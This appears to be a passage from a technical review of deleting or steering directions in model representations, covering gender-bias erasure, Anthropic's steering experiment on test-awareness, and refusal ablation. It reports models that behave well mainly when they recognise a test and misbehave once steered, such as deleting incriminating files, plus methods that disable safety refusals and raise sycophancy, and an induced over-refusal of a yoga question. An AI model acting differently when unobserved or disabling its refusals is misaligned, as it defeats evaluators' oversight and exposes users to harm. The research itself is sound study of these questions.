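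Training finds such directions when it rewards larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss on the last state before the output, in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. In 1,124 cases, a single direction could have a larger effect than copying the whole state. The learned direction did so in 1,096 of them, and its effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they trained from the same starting points with a loss that aimed to match the effect of copying the whole state, the median difference from that effect was 3 per cent, so the excess came mostly from the training objective.

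In six smaller models, directions trained with cross-entropy beat the whole copy at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, they changed the output even though the whole copy had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole copy does not expose every misleading direction. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole copy, so there is no excess to detect. In GPT-2, both learned directions have a larger effect than the whole copy, including the one that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore use their comparison to check the size of an effect, not whether a direction represents the concept.

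They did not test deletion or steering, so their figures don't apply here, but the same arithmetic does. If the state is (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the coordinates, deleting the whole state lowers the output by 1, while deleting only the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) lowers it by 1.207. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to remove a behaviour might suppress it through a route the network doesn't normally use and leave the usual route in place, which is what deleting v does in the small network.

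INLP, mean projection and LEACE are less prone to this problem because they choose directions from states and labels, without using the effect on the output. When a deletion is trained to stop a behaviour, the fact that the behaviour stopped is not enough to show that the deletion removed the intended concept.

### Does a model behave worse when it stops noticing tests?

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its results say little about how it will behave in use. Anthropic therefore tried to suppress this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and watched for worse behaviour. The reasoning is that of amnesic probing, but the method is steering, not projection. Projection removes whatever each state has along a direction. Steering subtracts the same vector from every state:

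x' = x − αv

Here α sets the strength of the steering. Steering moves states from tests and from ordinary use by the same amount, so their averages stay as far apart as before. At the layer of the edit, a newly trained linear probe could separate them just as well. A large α can also move a state past zero, so that it represents the opposite concept. Steering may stop the model from acting on its recognition of a test without erasing the information.

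The researchers steered against 14 vectors at every token. Ten came from sparse-autoencoder entries with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the states for contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. They tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without badly degrading the output, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

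The experiment used 100 invented scenarios that offer the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test in over 80 per cent of them, and it never misbehaved. Steering with each of the vectors made such remarks less common. With some vectors the model also began to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent without steering.

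As a control, the researchers steered against ten random autoencoder entries scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. This reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour, which is good evidence that a disturbance of that size does not produce the same effects by itself. The evidence is weaker for the four contrast vectors, because the researchers did not standardise their lengths.

The effect also depended on the test. Misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the final model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that its training also improved it in other ways.

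The rise has other possible explanations. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually comes before such an act. Anthropic suggests that steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning. The classifier for garbled text would not detect a mild impairment.

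The vectors may also have carried more than awareness of tests. Anthropic considers it unlikely that they directly encode ethical behaviour, because neither the prompts nor the autoencoder entries refer to it, but can't rule it out. A less direct overlap seems more plausible, since suppressing "Fake or suspicious content" could make a model less wary of suspicious requests whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. In longer simulated conversations, where this vector had some of the strongest effects, the model misbehaved by going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, not by pursuing harmful aims unprompted. Random entries don't control for a loss of wariness, so the comparison would also need vectors that reduce wariness but have no connection to tests. Feng and colleagues' experiment, which damaged refusal itself, shows that the concern is realistic.

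Unchanged behaviour is also ambiguous. In the financial scenarios, it could mean that the model is well behaved or that the suppression was incomplete, because a model that remarks on testing less often may still recognise tests.

The question has become more pressing with newer models. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model remarks on being tested significantly more often than earlier ones, and that its internal states can largely be used to tell tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

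Researchers can test a suppression method on a model whose behaviour is already known to depend on recognising tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently during evaluations. Researchers can check whether suppressing such a model's recognition of tests brings out the behaviour it was trained to show outside them, or only makes the model worse in general.

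## Did deleting gender directions remove gender bias?

One of the earliest uses of subspace deletion was to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. Whether it worked depends on what "bias" means. It can mean that "nurse" lies towards the female end of a gender direction, that "nurse" stays close to other stereotyped words, or that a system using the vectors treats men and women differently.

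### The line from "he" to "she"

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied word vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Google News articles. Such vectors can complete analogies by arithmetic, because subtracting "man" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

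Bolukbasi et al. (2016) computed a gender direction g that accounted for most of the variation in the differences between ten pairs of word vectors, such as "she" and "he". They projected g out of the vector for every word that isn't gendered by definition, then rescaled the vector to length 1. Words like "queen" kept their gender component. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" to differ only along g, which makes a neutral word like "babysit" equally similar to both.

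Ten crowd workers rated each of the 150 strongest analogies between "she" and "he". A majority judged 19 per cent of the analogies stereotypical before the edit and 6 per cent after it. The counterpart of "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points.

This is good evidence that the vectors produced fewer stereotyped analogies without losing their general quality. Bolukbasi and colleagues also concluded that applications could use the vectors without amplifying gender bias, but they tested analogies and similarities, not an application.

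They also recognised what they called indirect bias. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball" to gender. After the edit, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the line between the two sports, but "bookkeeper" still was. They reported only examples because they had no ground truth for how much of such a similarity is due to gender.

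### The neutralised words still cluster

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, observed that most pairs of words stay about as similar after the edit as before. Deleting the gender direction g lowers the dot product of two words only by the product of their cosines with g. The 327 occupation words that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined had an average absolute cosine with g of 0.08, so the dot product of two words at that average falls by only 0.0064. After the edit, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

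Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, judged by the original vectors, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without the labels. The clusters matched gender for 99.9 per cent of the words before the gender direction was deleted and 92.5 per cent after. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy fell only from 98.3 to 88.9 per cent. A second method trains new vectors with gender concentrated in one coordinate, then drops that coordinate. It did no better overall, with 85.6 per cent for the clusters and 96.5 per cent for the classifier.

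These results show that the edit left gender information in the vectors. It is less clear that all of this information is bias. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training camp", so the clusters partly separate clothing and childcare from sport, a difference that useful vectors should keep. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly note in the INLP paper that "chemist" may count as male-biased only because it is near other scientific words that used to lean male.

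Gonen and Goldberg, however, worry mainly about a program that screens CVs. If its training data favour men, it can learn to rate words associated with men more highly, even if no word has a component along g. Their experiments show that this is still possible with the vectors, but they didn't train such a program to see whether it would happen.

### One mean projection or 35 rounds of INLP?

Part of the problem was the choice of direction. Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten hand-picked differences, such as "woman" minus "man", from another set of word vectors. A linear classifier could still predict a word's gender label with 80.7 per cent accuracy. After ten rounds of INLP, accuracy was 54.4 per cent.

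Haghighatkhah and colleagues ran the same bias tests after a single mean projection. The association scores in the table measure the difference in how close male and female first names are to two groups of words. A score of zero means no difference. The neighbour score is the correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that were originally biased.

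| Test | Original | One mean projection | 35 INLP rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names with career or family | 0.738 | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| Names with maths or art | 0.584 | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| Names with science or art | 0.467 | 0.110 | −0.310 |
| Neighbour score for professions | 0.852 | 0.745 | 0.734 |
| Changed neighbours of first names, out of 66 | – | 24 | 56 |

INLP seems to do better on the first two associations, but it reverses the bias on the third. On average, the control described earlier, one mean projection followed by 34 random ones, matched INLP's score for career and family, scored slightly higher for maths and art, and was close to zero for science and art. So here too, the later INLP rounds probably helped by shrinking the space rather than by removing more gender information. Random projections alone mostly raised the scores, so the first, targeted projection was necessary.

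The single projection changed the neighbours of first names less than INLP did, as it did with random words. Of the 24 new neighbours it introduced, 14 were other first names, including five of the opposite gender, a change that removing gender should produce. INLP mostly introduced words that are not ordinary first names. For example, it changed the nearest neighbour of "robert" from "richard" to "pattinson".

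Mean projection and INLP both almost completely broke up the two gender clusters, which removing Bolukbasi and colleagues' direction had failed to do on a different set of vectors. Choosing a better direction stopped linear classifiers from predicting gender, but a neural network could still predict it with 81.6 per cent accuracy after mean projection and 85.0 per cent after INLP. The neighbour score barely fell, and many professions still had the same stereotyped neighbours.

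### Sorting biographies by profession

For a more practical test, Ravfogel and colleagues used the biographies mentioned in earlier sections, 393,423 short texts from the web labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They trained a linear classifier to predict the profession and measured bias by the gap in true-positive rates between women and men. For nurses, this is the share of female nurses whom the classifier recognises as nurses minus the same share for male nurses. The overall gap is the root mean square of the gaps for all professions.

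With BERT representations, INLP lowered the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy also fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. With simple word counts, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose slightly. The words whose weights changed most in the word-count version included "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but also some with no obvious link to gender.

The obvious alternative is to delete gendered words from the text. Ravfogel and colleagues compared INLP with earlier results for biographies without names and pronouns, using averaged word vectors. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women was 0.71 for the scrubbed biographies and 0.425 after INLP on the full text. Scrubbing worked better in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), where a CV-scoring tool trained on biased scores no longer reproduced the bias once gendered words were removed. But *Evaluating and Mitigating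 Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) warns that the remaining words may still reveal gender.

*LEACE* repeated the biography test with its own eraser:

| States and classifier | Accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original states | 79.3 | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3 | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1 | 0.158 |

The paper's wording is ambiguous, but the middle row apparently describes the classifier trained before the erasure. Retraining it on the same erased states, as in the last row, recovered 0.8 points of accuracy and reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

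### Why guardedness allows the gap to return

Linear guardedness makes the average score of every linear classifier the same for men and women. The true-positive gap depends on something else, namely how many men and women within one profession end up on the right side of the boundary. Suppose an erasure leaves just one number for each of 200 people:

| People | Number | Edited state |
|---|---|---|
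| Women who are nurses | 50 | 3 |
| Women in other professions | 50 | −1 |
| Men who are nurses | 20 | 1 |
| Men in other professions | 80 | 1 |

The average is 1 for both genders, so the states linearly guard gender. But a logistic regression trained to identify nurses will put its boundary between 1 and 3, because most people at 1 are not nurses. It identifies every female nurse and no male nurse, the largest possible gap between the genders, yet still classifies 90 per cent of the people correctly.

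A classifier trained before the erasure can't adapt to what remains, but retraining lets it learn to use any remaining signal that predicts profession, including signals that work better for one gender. This probably explains why the gap returned, although *LEACE* doesn't trace which signals the refitted classifier used.

INLP also retrains the last layer, yet its gap was only 0.095. This is probably because it trained each classifier within one profession, which pushed towards guardedness within professions. In the small example, this would bring the averages for female and male nurses, 3 and 1, together. But INLP also ran for 300 rounds on BERT and lost more accuracy, so we can't attribute the smaller gap to within-profession training alone.

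Haghighatkhah and colleagues offer some support for that explanation. They used only 28 mean projections, each based on the men and women in one profession, and reached a gap below 0.09 with 75.2 per cent accuracy. Their run of INLP reached a gap of 0.065 with 74.7 per cent accuracy. Even when men and women in a profession have equal averages, their error rates can differ, because one group's scores can be more spread out than the other's.

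A controlled experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues shows that narrowing the gap between groups can sharply reduce accuracy when the two labels are strongly associated. They predicted the sentiment of tweets and varied the share of positive tweets that came from speakers of African American English. When that share was 50 per cent, INLP lowered the gap between dialect groups from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy by one point. When it was 80 per cent, INLP lowered the gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84 to 67 per cent.

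The figure of 0.084 therefore supports the claim that one existing classifier's errors became less unequal, but not the claim that the erased states are safe to release for anyone to train on. The relevant figure for release is 0.158, and a different kind of classifier could do worse.

### Debiasing whole language models

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five methods on several language models. Two of them, INLP and SentenceDebias, delete subspaces. SentenceDebias extends Bolukbasi and colleagues' approach by swapping words like "he" and "she" in sentences and finding the main directions in which the versions differ.

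The table gives the results for gender. SEAT adapts the name and word association test to sentences, and scores nearer zero are better. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotyped wording to its opposite, so the ideal score is 50. The perplexities for BERT and GPT-2 are defined differently, so they aren't comparable.

| Model | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
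|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.62 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 4.5 |
| BERT with INLP | 0.20 | 57.3 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| BERT with SentenceDebias | 0.43 | 59.4 | 52.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 62.7 | 56.9 | 30.2 |
| GPT-2 with INLP | 0.12 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 42.5 |
| GPT-2 with SentenceDebias | 0.25 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 65.5 |

A model that chose at random would score 50, the ideal score, on both stereotype tests, so a model can look less biased by getting worse at language. That may have happened to GPT-2 with SentenceDebias, which improved the most on StereoSet but has more than twice the original perplexity. Getting worse at language is a poor explanation for BERT with SentenceDebias, whose CrowS-Pairs score improved by five points while its perplexity barely rose. But the same model improved by less than one point on StereoSet.

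The methods were less reliable for race. INLP raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for race from 62.3 to 68.0, further from the ideal. Meade and colleagues caution that although these benchmarks can reveal bias, a good score doesn't show that a model is free of it. After fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks, the models edited for gender performed within about a point of the originals. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped the edited models relearn any information the deletion had removed that those tasks required.

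### Do association scores predict biased decisions?

Most evidence suggests that scores like these don't predict unfair treatment, so researchers can't test only the vectors and skip the application. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared the word association test with unequal error rates in several tasks and languages. Positive correlations appeared only in very restricted settings, and many correlations were negative or absent.

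Later work found that part of the disagreement comes from mismatched tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using words taken from the applications. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to), but weak or absent for hate speech detection. Even for coreference, vectors with an association score of zero gave a difference of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy.

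The choice of dataset matters as much as the choice of words. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) tested a measure of bias in internal states that had correlated strongly with biased behaviour when both were measured on the same dataset. When the researchers computed the internal measure on another dataset, the correlation almost vanished (r² = 0.025). On the biographies, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that only some association measures tracked the bias of five fine-tuned models well.

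Recent hiring studies show that current models don't always favour the groups that stereotypes would suggest. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 29 language models and found that they tended to favour female and Black candidates and to penalise disabled ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no clear difference. If a model favours women, a deletion that stopped it from using gender should make it hire fewer of them. A test that only measures whether stereotyping has fallen could miss this effect or count it as harm.

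Equal hiring rates on one set of CVs don't show that a model has lost information about gender either. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) gave models 111 CVs for an IT job, with names that signalled race and gender. Steering the models along a direction associated with expertise changed how often they recommended hiring, so this direction can influence decisions. The study also found that tests of behaviour often understate the distinctions between groups that a model encodes internally. A different job or prompt might lead the model to use those distinctions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch in earlier work, where association scores changed but behaviour didn't.

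### A favourable case: documents from different sources

Deletion has worked much better for a different kind of bias. Search programs often represent each document by a vector and treat documents with a large dot product as similar. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) found that these vectors also reflect a document's language or source, so a German text may look more similar to an unrelated German text than to its Italian translation.

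Suppose every German vector contains an offset a, every Italian vector contains −a, and the rest of each vector depends only on content and is at right angles to a. If a·a = 0.1, the offset raises the similarity between two German documents by 0.1 and lowers the similarity between a German and an Italian document by 0.1. For a German query, an unrelated German text with a content similarity of 0.5 then scores 0.6 and ranks above the query's Italian translation, which falls from 0.65 to 0.55. LEACE makes the average vector the same for both languages, which removes the offset and puts the translation first.

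Fan and colleagues tested this on summaries of Swiss court decisions, using LEACE to erase language from the vectors of ten models. With the best model, E5-large, the matching German or Italian summary came first in 17.5 per cent of searches before erasure and 82.6 per cent after. With the weakest, MiniLM, the figure rose only from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent, since erasing language can't make up for a model's inability to process Italian. Erasing the source also helped group American bills and newspaper articles by topic. For one model, the share of documents in clusters dominated by their own topic rose from 38 to 55 per cent.

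The conditions were more favorable to erasure than in the gender experiments. The same decisions appeared in each language, so language was only weakly related to content, whereas gender and profession are associated. The program that used the vectors also computed a fixed dot product, so it could not learn to exploit any remaining language information, as a classifier could. Fan and colleagues measured the outcome they cared about, so their result directly supports the claim that the erasure made these searches less biased towards one language.

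To check for harm, they applied erasers fitted on one collection to benchmarks from elsewhere, covering legal search, news search and sentence similarity. Average performance didn't fall. Deleting the main directions of variation in the vectors, without using labels, considerably reduced performance on the same benchmarks. The checks on LEACE covered only two models and two erasers, and both erasers removed source. These checks therefore don't show whether erasing language, which produced the largest gains, harms other uses.

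However, erasing the source didn't improve searches among English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a few articles. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which erasing language with LEACE gave mixed results. They suggest it may matter that the earlier work matched short queries to documents, while theirs matched documents to one another.

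## What did refusal ablation show about clean deletion?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, deleting a single direction from the hidden states largely stopped these refusals. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

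Refusal is fragile if some small edit stops the refusals, whatever else that edit does. For a deletion of refusal to be clean, refusal would have to be one concept with a direction of its own, and the deletion would have to change nothing else.

### How fragile is refusal?

The evidence that refusal is fragile is strong for open chat models. Arditi and colleagues found the effect in five model families, and other groups have since found it in newer ones. The edit removes one dimension out of thousands, and self-repair by later layers did not restore the refusals. But the edit requires access to a model's internals, so the results provide little evidence about models that people can reach only through a website. Arditi and colleagues also caution that their findings may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

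Even in open models, the deletion did not always make the model comply with harmful requests. The edited Llama 2 70B complied 62.9 per cent of the time when it received only the request. That fell to 4.4 per cent when it also received its standard system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines, so the edited model could evidently still refuse. In Qwen models, whose system prompt is minimal, the prompt made little difference, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the prompts' wording alone doesn't explain why the two model families differ.

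Refusal also seems harder to disable in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that deletion increased compliance in four such models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. A chat model has to commit to refusing or complying by the first words of its answer, whereas a reasoning model can do so later. They also found that several answers generated from the same chain of thought agreed with one another much more than answers from different chains did, so the decision forms partly during the reasoning.

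For requests where the outcome depended on the chain of thought, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome in a small DeepSeek model trained to imitate a larger one. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the decision formed gradually. The models differ in both size and training, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two matters.

### Is refusal one concept?

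The evidence for this is much weaker. Arditi and colleagues say that the direction's meaning is unclear and that it could represent "harm" or "danger". Harmful and harmless requests differ both in how dangerous they are and in whether the model refuses them, so the labels cannot separate the two. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that did separate them, finding that a model's states could still mark a request as harmful when an attack had suppressed the refusal. Deleting a direction might therefore stop refusals by making requests look harmless or by breaking the link between recognising harm and declining, and counting refusals would not show which had happened.

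Arditi and colleagues also chose among candidate directions partly by their effect on refusal. So, as with the trained directions discussed earlier, their success shows that a direction can control refusal, but not that the model normally relies on that direction alone.

Other directions can also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained sets of perpendicular directions so that deleting any mixture of them with non-negative weights would suppress refusal. The set of all such mixtures is called a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the mixtures worked less consistently as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

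A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two coordinates exceeds 1.5, and both coordinates are 1 for a harmful request. Deleting either coordinate lowers the sum to 1, and the model stops refusing. Deleting the mixed direction (0.6, 0.8) also stops the refusal, because it lowers the sum to 0.04. Deleting (0.6, −0.8), whose weights have opposite signs, leaves the sum at 1.96, so the model still refuses. Deleting any mixture with non-negative weights stops the refusal, so these directions form a two-dimensional cone even though refusal depends on only one quantity, the sum.

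Perpendicular directions can still influence each other. If r and v are at right angles, deleting v leaves a state's component along r unchanged at that layer, but a later layer may use the component along v to compute what it adds along r. Suppose that layer adds half a unit along r for each unit along v, and the state starts with one unit along each. The component along r then grows to 1.5, but it stays at 1 if v is deleted. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

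They therefore looked for directions that pass a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if deleting either one leaves the cosine between the model's state and the other unchanged at every layer. They found several that came close to passing. Each suppressed refusal more than a random direction did, although the effect shrank with each new direction. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting several together suppressed refusal more than deleting one, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are.

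This evidence doesn't show whether the model uses all these mechanisms on ordinary requests, because training selected these directions, too, for their effect on refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that inputs optimised to weaken one of the independent directions could do so, but ordinary requests may not affect it in the same way.

The word "refusal" also covers several kinds of behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others concerned questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the safety categories were more similar to one another than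 to the rest.

When two directions have a cosine of 0.5, deleting one removes only a quarter of the other's squared length, so a deletion aimed at safety refusals should leave much of the other refusal directions in place. Safety refusals collapsed, but in four of the other categories the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests they should have declined. Joad and colleagues had balanced the test so that the unedited models declined 50 per cent, so most of the refusal in these categories survived, as expected.

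The categories of refusal partly overlap. Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more harmful and more harmless requests, in similar proportions. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. When Joad and colleagues split the states into sparse-autoencoder features, they found a core shared by many categories and a long tail of specialised features. They estimated each direction from only 32 requests of each kind, and sampling noise tends to make estimated directions look less alike. But noise would not explain why the directions group by category, or why deleting the safety direction spared the other kinds of refusal.

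*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals triggered by a harmful request with refusals ordered by the prompt, such as an instruction to decline everything. In two small models, deleting one direction was enough to suppress the refusals triggered by harmful requests, and different ways of choosing that direction worked about equally well. The same deletion had little effect when a prompt ordered the model to refuse harmless requests. This fits the results from the edited Llama 2 models, which mostly refused again when they received written safety guidelines.

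Wang and colleagues also looked for a subspace that controls refusal in general. Deleting even five dimensions had little effect on refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, and it made Qwen2.5-3B incoherent. But they estimated the subspace from texts in which the model had already refused or agreed, so it may capture features of written refusals rather than what causes a model to refuse. A better choice of directions might need fewer dimensions.

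### Did anything else change?

Arditi and colleagues checked for side effects mainly with standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU (exam questions), ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics) rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. But all five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test is close to the subject matter of refusal, because some of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation.

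These results are good evidence that the edited models kept most of their knowledge, but weak evidence that nothing else changed. The tests presented questions as plain text rather than in the chat format in which the models normally refuse, and they did not measure the models' behavior toward users or their moral judgments. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that every coherence measure they used has flaws.

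The drop in TruthfulQA score also depends on which direction is deleted. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction to suppress refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. Deleting it lowered the score by about 40 per cent less, on average, than deleting the difference between class means. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the trained direction and to 52.8 with the mean difference. Some of the damage therefore came from an imprecise choice of direction rather than from removing refusal itself.

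Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, suppressed refusal in three chat models and tested other safety-related behaviours that Arditi and colleagues had not measured. Nearly all of them changed. Most consistently, the models became more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations unnecessarily. Scores on commonsense moral judgements fell by up to 26 per cent, but the drop varied greatly between models. Llama-3.1-8B became much worse at these judgements and more willing to agree with toxic statements, while Qwen-2.5-7B hardly changed on either measure.

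Reasoning scores, by contrast, changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. The earlier tests had mostly measured the abilities that the deletion affects least.

Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause of the rise in sycophancy but did not test it. Another possibility is that refusing a request and disagreeing with a user rely on some of the same mechanisms. The deletion would then weaken both behaviors, and the rise in sycophancy would come from losing those shared mechanisms rather than from damage to an unrelated concept. Either way, someone who wanted to remove only the refusal of harmful requests would have removed more than that.

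Yamaguchi and colleagues report that deletion also harmed the general abilities of reasoning models. It generally lowered scores on AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (difficult reasoning puzzles), typically by 5 to 30 per cent of the original score. Question difficulty cannot fully explain the drop, because GPQA was the only test on which Siu and colleagues found no substantial change in chat models. Refusal may overlap more with general reasoning in reasoning models. Small disturbances could also accumulate over a long chain of thought, an effect that short multiple-choice answers would not reveal. The two studies used different models and methods, so they cannot settle which explanation is right.

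### Why zero can be the wrong value

In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) deleted the refusal direction from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model that carries information forward in a running memory instead of looking back at earlier tokens through attention. After an ordinary projection, which set the component along that direction to zero, the model's output was strings of digits and fragments of words. When they set the component to a reference value instead, the model wrote coherent text.

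Their explanation is that the strength of a concept is an affine function of the state (a dot product plus a constant), so zero strength need not correspond to a zero component along the concept's direction. Suppose the states average 12 along some direction when a model refuses and 8 when it complies. The affine edit sets the component to 8, which corresponds to the absence of refusal. Projection sets it to 0, as in the earlier comparison with LEACE, and so moves a typical complying state by twice the distance between the two groups.

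Both edits remove the same information, so the nonsense must have come from where the projection put the states. It is not evidence that the direction carried something essential to language.

The same reasoning makes a successful ablation harder to interpret. In the example, zero lies well beyond the average for complying states, on the side away from refusal, so projecting to zero pushes the model strongly towards compliance rather than only removing refusal.

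Marshall and colleagues saw this collapse in only one model, and the models in Arditi and colleagues' study stayed coherent after ordinary projection. In preliminary experiments, LEACE, a smaller edit, did not make refusal easier to control and often made the results worse.

### When removing one kind of refusal changes the others

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested whether they could remove one category of refusal and keep the rest. They used five categories: harmful requests, copyright, sexual content, deception and other breaches of policy. For each one, they deleted a two-dimensional subspace, then measured how strongly the model favoured the word "refuse" over "comply" on requests from every category. The table gives the average absolute change in the log odds. A change of 4 multiplies or divides the odds by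 about 55.

| Model | Deleted category | Other categories, average | Other categories, largest | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

The deletions were hardly selective. On average, the category with the largest side effect changed more than the one the researchers targeted. Removing random subspaces had tiny effects, but this shows only that deleting an arbitrary pair of dimensions would not cause such large changes.

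This result is partly expected, because the deleted subspaces still contained directions that track the general choice between refusing and complying, and removing those should affect every category. The result is therefore strong evidence that the categories share this decision, but weaker evidence that a model's knowledge of copyright, for example, overlaps with its knowledge of deception. The experiment also measured only the models' preference between two words, not what they would have written in full answers.

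Deleting more dimensions made the ablation less selective. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, deleting a single direction changed the target by 2.1 and the other categories by 1.2. Deleting two dimensions changed them by 4.3 and 3.8. Deleting a third raised the change in the other categories to 5.1 but left the change in the target about the same, at 4.2.

Removing a subspace labelled "refusal" does not reliably reduce refusal. Some deletions raised the preference for refusing, as happened with copyright and sexual content in Gemma-2-9B. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such subspaces help the model make finer distinctions, and that without them it defaults to caution.

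The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the deception subspace greatly changed responses to harmful and sexual requests, while deleting the subspaces for those requests had much less effect on deception. Overlap between two subspaces is symmetric, so it cannot explain this difference. Sharma and colleagues propose that deleting a subspace affects other concepts more when it lies close to the directions that track the refusal decision. Results from their smaller models broadly support this, but in some of the larger models, subspaces further from those directions had larger effects.

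They found a similar pattern in sycophancy. Deleting the subspace for flattering agreement about one topic, such as history, also changed how readily the models agreed with false claims about mathematics or science. They did not test whether removing refusal changes sycophancy, or the reverse. The evidence for that link comes from Siu and colleagues, who suppressed refusal but not sycophancy.

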